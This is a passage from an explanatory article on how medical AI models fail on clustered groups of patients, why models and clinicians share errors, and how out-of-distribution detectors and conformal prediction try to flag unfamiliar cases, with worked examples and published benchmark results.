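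Changing a model's settings may not make its answers much more varied. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite research on computer code in which a language model's programs varied less than those in its training data. Adjusting the randomness setting or the prompt did not fix this. The finding may not apply to medical advice. If a model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can update it, so a cluster of errors may appear or disappear without the hospital changing anything.

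Clinicians' errors probably vary more than a model's. Two doctors have different training and experience, and the same doctor may judge a case differently at the end of a night shift. One doctor's bias affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a model's affects every patient whose data it processes. But doctors learn from similar textbooks and patients, so they share some biases. For example, the dermatologists who read the Stanford photographs, like the algorithms, did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases.

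### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to read scans from 10,000 patients a year. Of these, 200 have a type of implant that was rare in the training data. The classifier is wrong about half of the patients with the implant and 4% of everyone else.

| | With the implant | Without it | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 50% | 4% | 4.9% |
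| Errors per year | 100 | 392 | 492 |

The overall error rate of 4.9% is so close to the 4% rate among patients without implants that it doesn't reveal the cluster. Implant patients are 2% of the total but account for 20% of the errors. Someone who knew only the overall rate would expect about 1 error in the next 20 implant patients, but there will be about 10.

A small audit may also miss the problem. A random sample of 100 patients includes an average of two with the implant, and about 13% of such samples include none.

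### Hidden stratification

A label such as "hip fracture" covers several kinds of case that look different and may need different treatment. Nobody can measure a model's accuracy on each kind unless the kinds are labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification, and they report real clusters of errors in similar patients in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

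One test used a hip-fracture classifier from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, which had an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The classifier's sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% for "cervical" fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for subtle fractures. Cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total but, by these figures, about 7 of the 12 fractures the classifier missed.

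In their second, more worrying example, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a classifier trained on the NIH's public chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so films with a drain show patients whom doctors have already treated. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

| Collapsed lungs | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
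|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

The classifier was therefore worst at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal. A hospital that saw only the AUROC of 0.87 would have had no reason to suspect this.

Rarity alone does not cause errors to cluster in a group of patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of the limbs. Metal hardware appeared in 11% of the images, but the classifier's AUROC on these was 0.98, against 0.91 overall, probably because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease was much more common, yet the AUROC for it was 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. A patient with an implant is at risk of a wrong result if the implant hides or resembles the finding the model is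 looking for, or if the model has learned to associate the implant with a particular answer.

Hospitals often check a model's performance by age, sex and race because they have those details on record, but errors can cluster in groups defined by other features. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify patches of mammograms. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses, though density affected false alarms. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that clinical records don't include.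 Investigators can use clustering algorithms to look for these groups, but a clinician still has to judge what the patients in a group have in common.

### What clusters do to a confidence interval

The usual confidence interval for an error rate assumes that errors on different patients are independent. If the test patients come in groups and errors cluster within those groups, the interval is too narrow. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the errors of two patients from the same group, or equivalently the share of the total variation in errors that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 when an error on one patient doesn't help predict an error on another in the same group, and 1 when the model is either right about everyone in a group or wrong about everyone.

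If each group contributes m patients to the test, the variance of the estimated error rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same precision. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

Suppose a large hospital network sends all its implant patients to specialist clinics, which make up 2% of its clinics. To test the classifier, the network picks 20 clinics at random and takes 50 patients from each. With the error rates above:

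variation between clinics = 0.02 × (0.50 − 0.0492)² + 0.98 × (0.04 − 0.0492)² ≈ 0.0041

total variation = 0.0492 × (1 − 0.0492) ≈ 0.0468

ρ ≈ 0.0041 / 0.0468 ≈ 0.089

design effect ≈ 1 + 49 × 0.089 ≈ 5.3

The 1,000 patients therefore provide only about as much information as 190 independent patients would. An analyst who ignored the grouping would report a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 3.1.

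Even the corrected interval can be misleading. A sample of 20 clinics has about a two-in-three chance of including no implant clinic. The analyst would then see an error rate of about 4%, estimate ρ as close to zero and report a narrow interval. If the sample included one implant clinic, the error rate would be about 6.3%. No formula can correct for a group that is missing from the test data, so it's safer to seek out implant patients and test the model on them separately.

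Films of the same patient can also form a cluster. The NIH collection has 112,120 films of 30,805 people, an average of 3.6 per person. If errors on films of the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be about 2.3, and a developer who counted every film as a separate patient would overstate the precision of the results.

### Hospitals that share a model

Suppose 50 hospitals like the one in the example use the same classifier. Together, they will make about 5,000 errors a year in implant patients. A patient who gets a wrong result and takes the scan to another of these hospitals will get the same wrong result, because the same model is analyzing the same image. If the second hospital used a different model that was also wrong for half of implant patients, but whose errors were unrelated to the first model's, both models would be wrong for 25% of implant patients instead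 of 50%.

When hospitals share a model, it is likely to make the same error on a particular kind of patient at each of them. Its error rate can still differ between hospitals, as the tests of Epic's sepsis model showed.

Errors can also be easier to find when many hospitals use the same model. A small hospital with 10 implant patients a year would see about 5 errors and might attribute them to bad luck. Fifty such hospitals would see about 250, enough to establish a pattern if they compared records. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove if every decision depends on one algorithm.

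"Algorithmic monoculture" means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their mathematical model, two firms, in random order, each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Under certain conditions, each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

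The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which has to take the second name on the shared algorithm's list because the first firm has taken the top one. A separate ranking would bring in new information. In the cases to which the theorem applies, if two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is on average better than the second name on the same list. The second firm can therefore gain from a separate ranking even if it is slightly less accurate than the shared one.

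Hospitals don't compete for patients in this way, so the theorem doesn't show that sharing a diagnostic model makes care worse. Its point about information still applies to medicine, because a second, independent reading can reveal something that running the same model again cannot. Even in hiring, the harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market with shared advice and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

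### Different models that fail the same people

Buying a different model helps only if it fails on different patients. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested this with nine commercial systems, three each for judging the sentiment of text, recognizing spoken commands and reading facial expressions. For each item in 11 datasets, they counted how many of the three competing systems got it wrong, and they called it a "systemic failure" if all three did.

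On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472). They failed together on 12.9%. In all 11 datasets, joint failures were more common than they would have been if errors were independent.

Model updates rarely helped the people whom every system failed. Toups and colleagues studied systems that became more accurate from one year to the next. Of the items such a system had got wrong, both competitors had also got 27% wrong, but these shared failures made up only about 10% of the items it improved on. One Amazon update fixed 78 failures shared by all three systems and created 78 new ones. A more accurate version of a model may therefore leave a known error cluster unfixed, so a hospital needs to test the new version on the affected patients.

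The study's only medical data were Daneshjou and colleagues' 656 photographs of skin lesions, which two algorithms and two dermatologists had judged benign or malignant. Both algorithms were wrong on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often for the darkest skin than they would have been if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The overlap between the two dermatologists' errors did not differ significantly by skin tone, but it was greater than the overlap between the algorithms' errors in every group. A second dermatologist might therefore be less of a safeguard than a second algorithm, although the study compared only two of each, and splitting 656 photographs by skin tone leaves small groups.

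Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

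Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. A hospital that uses one model to check another's advice could therefore miss errors that both models make. The study's questions covered many subjects besides medicine, so its results can't be used to predict how often two models would make the same error about a patient.

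Shared training data are one likely cause. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a group that makes up a share p of the population. The chance that a random training sample of n people includes nobody from the group is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of 1 in 1,000 and a sample of 1,000, this is about 37%. Reducing it to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. If the sample includes nobody from the group, every model trained on it may fail on patients from that group, and retraining on the same data with a different random starting point will not help. Retraining can help if the data contain enough information about the group and the error came from chance in the training process.

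Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared data explained their results, because the companies disclose little about how they build their systems.

### How much agreement should one expect?

All these comparisons depend on how often models would fail together if they had nothing in common. Independence is a demanding standard, because some cases are harder than others for any model. The implant example shows why. Suppose a second model, built from different data, has the same error rates as the first (50% for implant patients and 4% for the rest), and that the two models' errors are independent within each group. Both models are then wrong for 0.66% of patients:

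0.02 × 0.50² + 0.98 × 0.04² ≈ 0.0066

If the two models' errors were independent, they would fail together 0.24% of the time (their overall error rates multiplied, 0.0492²). They actually fail together 2.7 times as often, although the only thing they share is difficulty with implants.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data using a method from educational testing, which estimates the probability that model j answers question i correctly as:

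P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ converts the total into a probability. After this adjustment for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the results don't show the monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. The excess appeared as they added other companies' models to the comparison. They could not tell whether the HELM models are independent or too alike for the method to detect their similarity. They also proved that a flexible enough allowance for difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement, so the choice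 of baseline is partly a matter of judgement.

Difficulty seems to explain much of the overlap in errors in the dermatology data. When both dermatologists were right about a lesion, the two algorithms' errors coincided no more than independence would predict. Difficulty seems to be only part of the explanation in the commercial data, where every system misclassified some facial expressions on which all or most human labellers agreed. Toups and colleagues estimate that difficulty alone could account for the commercial results only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average.

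When both models fail an implant patient, the result for the patient is the same whatever the cause, but the hospital needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If the cause is missing data, the hospital can expect a model trained on more implant patients to help. If the implant hides the part of the body the doctor needs to see, the patient probably needs another kind of scan.

Hedden and Raghavan question whether monoculture is as harmful as its critics claim, but their argument is weak in medicine, except where a model rations something scarce, such as specialist appointments. They respond to the main objection, that a person rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected by every firm that uses it, by arguing that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They concede that this would not hold if firms hired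 everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, since separate algorithms would then give more people a job. Diagnosis is closer to the threshold case, because a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent another patient from getting one.

They accept that several different algorithms contain more information than one equally good algorithm. A single system that combined them could do as well or better, but they are unsure whether building one is practical.

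### Why supervision may not break the pattern

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch a model's errors. In the implant example, if ten doctors share the 10,000 patients equally, each sees about 20 implant patients a year. The model makes about 10 errors on them and 39 on the doctor's other patients. A doctor could correct every error and still not notice the link to implants. Doctors may also never learn of some errors, such as a missed tumour that another hospital diagnoses a year later.

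Clinicians also tend to follow wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, participants read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

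About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions, which might have exposed the bias. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that these explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from following incorrect advice. Written cases lack much of what a doctor would learn at the bedside, so the loss of accuracy in practice could be larger or smaller. But wrong advice also gets through in real clinics, as it did in the Kenyan evaluation.

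*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experience teaches doctors which advice to ignore. In the study, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians saw the outcome immediately after each decision.

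The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. The physicians' treatment decisions helped to hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. Comparing the groups as a whole would therefore seem to confirm the labels. To see the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, or only the untreated ones.

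In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians did not realize this. They saw only the label and the outcomes, so trusting the label at first was reasonable. Doctors in practice know much more about their patients, but they rarely get such quick or clear feedback.

Warning people about an AI system's errors can help to some extent. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were more common. They received advice from an AI system that repeatedly made the same kind of error. In the first of three experiments, with 175 university students, those told that the system was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment.

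In the third, however, participants who had the system's advice still made more errors than those who worked alone, even though the warning gave some protection. The task was easy enough to do well without help, so the advice could add little except errors. A system that helped with harder cases might still be worth having. Vicente and Matute also describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. Hospital staff may therefore keep making some of a faulty model's errors after it is switched off.

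## Flagging an unfamiliar patient before the output is used

Clinicians miss many of a model's errors, so some developers add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that runs before anyone sees the output. If the detector flags a patient as unfamiliar, the system withholds the model's answer and sends the case to a human reader.

Simple rules can flag some of these cases using the patient's age, the body part scanned and the make of the scanner, all of which the hospital records. Its software can then block an adult lung model from running on a child or on a scan of the abdomen. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, list misrouted scans among the common failures of systems in use. But rules can't catch problems that aren't recorded. Anthony and colleagues point out that ink on a skin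 photograph doesn't show up in the data stored with the image, so only a check of the image itself can find it.

### Score, threshold, referral

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the general rule. A function g turns the patient's data x into a confidence score, and τ is the threshold:

if g(x) ≥ τ, use the model's prediction; otherwise, withhold it

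Developers set τ using familiar cases kept out of training. With 1,000 such scans, they might sort the scores and put τ just above the 50th lowest, so that 95% of familiar scans pass. Detectors that measure unfamiliarity instead of confidence work the same way, except that they flag high scores instead of low ones.

Developers can set the rate of false flags using familiar cases alone, but to estimate how many unfamiliar patients the detector will catch, they need examples of such patients, and the estimate depends on which examples they choose. They usually report an AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar case as stranger than a random familiar one. They also report the share of unfamiliar cases that pass unflagged when 95% of familiar cases do. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 and let 95% of unfamiliar cases pass.

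### Four scores and their weaknesses

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a logit, z, for each of K diagnoses and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. The score is the largest probability:

maximum softmax probability = largest of e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Using a model's confidence to flag unfamiliar patients assumes that confidence will be low for patients unlike those in the training data. This assumption can fail. The logistic model described earlier gave a patient far outside its training range a risk above 99.9999%. Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 2 and −3.

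The energy score keeps that information by adding up the evidence for all the diagnoses:

energy = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The first pair of logits has an energy of about −10 and the second about −2. Familiar images tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy, so a detector would treat the second patient as less familiar. But because energy is calculated from the logits, the detector will miss an unfamiliar image that happens to produce a large one.

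The Mahalanobis distance uses the numbers in the network's internal representation of the image, h. Developers calculate the average representation μ for each diagnosis in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The distance from a new patient to a diagnosis c is:

distance = √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

The score is the distance to the nearest diagnosis. The same formula is easier to follow with laboratory values. Urea and creatinine, two blood tests of kidney function, usually rise together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9. A patient with both values two standard deviations above average is at a distance of 2.1. If urea is two standard deviations above average but creatinine is two below, the distance is 8.9, because the combination is unusual even though neither value is remarkable alone.

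Dividing by the usual spread can also hide a real change, because a large difference in a feature that varies widely among familiar patients adds little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues think this explains why the Mahalanobis score, when tested on skin photographs, detected red ink, which resembles the lesions, much better than black ink. Colour differences lay mostly along directions in which the network's features already varied a lot, so they added little to the distance. Across 40 detectors, when the foreign mark didn't look like a lesion, AUROC fell by an average of 0.071 for those based on internal features and 0.015 for those based on the classifier's output.

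Anthony and colleagues tested whether the cause was what the classifier had learned to look for. They trained classifiers to recognize enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and then added small squares to the test images. The detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, the detector found dark squares more easily. A detector built on a classifier's features may therefore overlook things the classifier has learned to ignore, even if those things make the classifier's predictions less accurate.

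Ensembles use disagreement. Developers train M copies of a model from different random starting points and compare their predictions p₁ to p_M with the average, p̄:

disagreement = (1/M) × [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²]

Five models that give risks of 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 20% have the same average as five that all give 60%, but their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.06 instead of zero. The training data force the copies to agree about familiar patients, but their random differences may show on unfamiliar ones. However, copies trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut and agree on a wrong answer. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Jaeger and colleagues found that disagreement between such runs did no better under distribution shift than a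 score meant for ordinary ambiguity, although they had expected it to be especially useful there.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a proven error rate. The system lists possible diagnoses instead of giving one, and the list includes the true diagnosis for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has 999 past patients with known diagnoses whose data the developers didn't use to train the model. For each patient, it calculates s, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It sorts these values and takes the 900th smallest as the cutoff, q. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is no more than q. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, their value of s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance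 that it ranks among the lowest 900, which would put the true diagnosis on the list, is therefore at least 90%.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces longer lists. The hospital can refer patients whose lists are too long to be useful.

The guarantee doesn't apply to an unfamiliar patient, because the patient isn't a random draw from the same population and their value of s may be more likely to rank high. If the patient's disease isn't among the model's options, the list can never include it. Statisticians can adjust the calculation when they know how the population has changed, but they seldom know this for a single unusual patient.

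Even without any shift, the 90% is an average over all patients. If 2% of patients have the implant from the earlier example, the lists could include the true diagnosis for 50% of them and 91% of everyone else, and still average just above 90%.

A hospital can set an OOD detector's threshold in the same way. This guarantees that the detector will flag no more than, say, 5% of familiar patients on average, but not that it will catch any unfamiliar ones.

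### Which scores work on medical images

The widest comparison on medical images is OpenMIBOOD, in which Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets from three fields. All 24 detectors work with an already trained classifier without retraining it, and each field had its own classifier. The first distinguished dividing cells from lookalikes on tissue slides, the second identified the instrument visible in videos of gallbladder operations, and the third was the Alzheimer's classifier described earlier.

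For the tissue slides, the "near" unfamiliar images showed other types of tumour, some of them in dogs, and the "far" images showed cell samples prepared with different stains. For the videos, near images showed other instruments and operations, including robotic surgery on pigs, and far images showed bowel polyps and cataract surgery. The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors. The far AUROCs are simple averages over the three fields.

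| Detector | Near: tissue | Near: surgery | Near: brain | Near: average | Far: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Residual | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
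| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Residual measures how far a patient's features extend in directions that barely vary in the training data, and ViM combines this with the energy score. The four detectors that use internal features did much better than the three that use only the classifier's output. When the detectors were set to pass 95% of familiar images, softmax also passed 92% of the unfamiliar images that resembled them, little better than guessing. ViM passed 49%, and the many-layer Mahalanobis score passed 12%.

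Energy's AUROC of 0.40 on the surgical videos means it tended to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than the ones that really were. Softmax scores had a similar problem. When the classifier labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% in ordinary gallbladder operations but 94% in the pig operations, which it had never seen. It seems to have used "grasper" as a default for anything that didn't clearly fit another label.

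Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the top result may be misleading. The many-layer score uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it readily detects a new scanner or stain. It separated slides of a dog tumour from a different laboratory and scanner almost perfectly. It did much worse on slides of a different human tumour that came from the same laboratory and scanner as the training data. A patient with an unusual disease, scanned on the hospital's usual machine, is more like the second case. The method also needs some examples of unfamiliar images to set its weights, and a hospital may not have any.

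The rankings differ from those on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, where scores based on the classifier's output do better. Gutbrod and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. Medical images vary less than photographs, with a standard deviation in pixel brightness of about 0.15 for the tissue and surgical images and 0.23 for ImageNet. Medical classifiers also usually have only a few labels. For both reasons, familiar images may form tighter groups in the network's internal representation, which would make distance from those groups more informative.

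Research on photographs supports the idea that the choice of detector depends on the classifier. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the best detectors changed with how tightly a network groups its training images and how far the new images departed from them. They could pick a good shortlist of detectors for a new network from the grouping alone. If the same is true in medicine, a hospital can't assume that a detector from a published ranking will suit a different classifier.

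Some published tests are also much easier than these. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in separating 50 brain MRIs from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. A detector like this could stop someone from uploading the wrong file. The paper leaves brain CT scans and damaged MRI scans, which it describes as a harder test, to future work.

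### Using the training data or known outliers

A vendor usually can't send its training images to every hospital, so most detectors work from a summary of them. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each new scan with the original images. The hospital and the vendor jointly train a small network to separate the scan from the vendor's training images that share its predicted diagnosis, exchanging only the network's parameters. The score is the number of training rounds this takes, which is lower for an unfamiliar scan than for one that resembles the training images.

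On three tests with foreign objects or markings, DIsoN had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the next best method. In one test, where the unfamiliar films were chest X-rays with pacemakers, DIsoN let through 61% of them at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar films. On the "near" tissue images from OpenMIBOOD, its AUROC was 0.69. DIsoN takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes per scan, and the vendor has to keep its training data available for as long as hospitals use the system.

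Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's RF-Deep instead learns from known examples of unfamiliar scans. It checks a model that outlines lung tumours on CT. Given a scan showing some other disease, the model usually outlines something anyway, so RF-Deep takes the model's internal features from around the supposed tumour. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses these features to classify the scan as familiar or unfamiliar. As few as 20 scans of each kind are enough to train it.

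RF-Deep had an AUROC of 0.96 on scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs and 0.93 on chest scans from patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. A Mahalanobis score using the same network's features had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85. On two collections not used to train RF-Deep, one of COVID-19 and one of breast cancer, RF-Deep had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.97.

These are good results, but the unfamiliar scans always came from different collections than the familiar ones. Some of the success could come from recognizing the collection, as with the early COVID-19 classifiers, though the results on unseen collections make this less of a concern. RF-Deep also did poorly when the supposed tumour was small. In the mode its developers recommend for general use, it missed 69% of the blood-clot scans with the smallest outlined areas.

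### Health records

There is less evidence on detectors for risk scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) cites earlier research in which many detectors failed to identify unfamiliar patients from tables of medical data. It proposes a way to test detectors and illustrates it with intensive-care records from Amsterdam. Because it was still unclear whether detectors developed for images would work on health records, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) built a larger benchmark in *Unmasking the Chameleons*. It covers near and far shifts and uses the records of tens of thousands of intensive-care patients at several hospitals.

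Records raise problems that images don't, because they mix numbers with categories and many values are missing when no doctor ordered the test. A detector might flag a patient because of a dangerous combination of results, or because a laboratory had started reporting in different units. The Amsterdam study recommends checking which items most affect the score and whether they matter clinically. That would help staff decide whether to call a doctor or the laboratory's computer department.

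### Unfamiliar patients and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether a patient is unfamiliar to the model, but a doctor wants to know whether the model's output is wrong. Models misread some familiar patients' scans, and they can correctly read an unfamiliar patient's scan, for example when it shows an obvious fracture.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers have confused these two questions. In most papers on OOD detection, researchers say they want to catch a classifier's errors, but then test whether the detector separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A detector's score therefore rises when it flags an unfamiliar image that the classifier got right, and falls when it flags a familiar image that the classifier got wrong. Researchers may also disagree about which images are unfamiliar, for example whether a new breed of ape counts when a classifier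 has learned to distinguish apes from bears.

They propose instead to measure the classifier's errors on the images that the detector accepts. They sort the images by the detector's confidence score, accept the top few and calculate the error rate among them, then repeat with more images until all are accepted. The average of these error rates is lower if the detector ranks the images that the classifier gets wrong at the bottom.

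By this measure, no method tested beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts in photographs, wildlife camera images and tissue slides. On tissue images that differed from those in training, the average error rate was 6.3% with softmax and 9.5% with the Mahalanobis distance, using the same type of network. Specialized OOD detectors were better mainly when the images were completely unrelated to the classifier's task.

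Softmax was close to guessing in OpenMIBOOD, but that study measured something different. Images from a new hospital often show a disease the classifier was trained to recognize, and it classifies many of them correctly. Softmax doesn't identify these images as foreign, but it may still be lower for the ones the classifier gets wrong. Only one of Jaeger and colleagues' six main datasets was medical, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a separate medical imaging benchmark where there was also no score better than softmax across all sources of failure.

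A hospital might therefore want two checks, one for unfamiliar images and one for likely errors, but each adds false flags. If each wrongly flags 5% of familiar patients, independently of the other, together they wrongly flag nearly 10%.

The two checks would still miss errors on images that look familiar and get a confident answer. The rotation test by Shu and colleagues, described earlier, might catch some of these, because missed diagnoses were more common among the X-rays whose internal representation changed most. They propose automatically accepting answers for the steadier half, sending the least steady quarter to a clinician and withholding answers with low confidence. They didn't run any OOD detectors on these images, so it's unclear whether one would have found the same errors.

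Referral may not be the only remedy for those patients. For collapsed lungs, the classifier's AUROC was higher in the least steady quarter than in the steadiest (0.89 against 0.84, with the condition equally common in both). It ranked the patients well but gave too many of those with collapsed lungs a score below the threshold. A lower threshold for this group could catch some of the missed cases but would also produce more false positives. Patients in this group were also 11 years younger on average, and 20% were Black, compared with 14% in the steadiest quarter. If a hospital referred all of them, the patients still receiving AI-assisted readings would be a somewhat older and whiter group.

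### The alert burden

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are unfamiliar to the model. A detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar patients and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags, about one in four, are correct. If 2 in 1,000 patients were unfamiliar instead of 20, the detector would still raise about 52 flags, and fewer than 2 would be correct.

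These rates are close to those of RF-Deep in its recommended mode on the blood-clot scans, and many detectors do worse. The table below applies some of the miss rates above to the same 1,000 patients. The detectors were tested on different images, so the table gives only a rough idea of the range.

| Detector and test | Caught, of 20 | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Deep, blood-clot scans | 16 | 65 | 25% |
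| ViM, near shifts in OpenMIBOOD | 10 | 59 | 17% |
| DIsoN, pacemakers | 8 | 57 | 14% |
| Softmax, near shifts in OpenMIBOOD | 2 | 51 | 3% |

The benefit looks smaller still when measured in errors. Suppose the model has the error rates from the implant example (50% for the unfamiliar patients and 4% for the others) and, within each group, the detector is as likely to flag a right answer as a wrong one. The model then makes about 49 errors, and the 65 flagged scans include 10 of them, three times as many as 65 scans chosen at random would. The other 39 errors remain among the scans that pass, so the error rate among the outputs doctors see falls only from 4.9% to 4.2%.

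The 5% rate of false flags also holds only if the hospital's ordinary patients resemble the cases used to set the threshold. If the hospital has a different scanner, a sensitive detector may flag almost everyone. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan say this often makes existing detectors too sensitive for practical use. The hospital should therefore set the threshold on its own patients, after checking that the model is accurate for them. A sudden rise in flags suggests that something has changed for all patients, and the next section describes how to monitor for such changes.

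### Who reads the flagged cases

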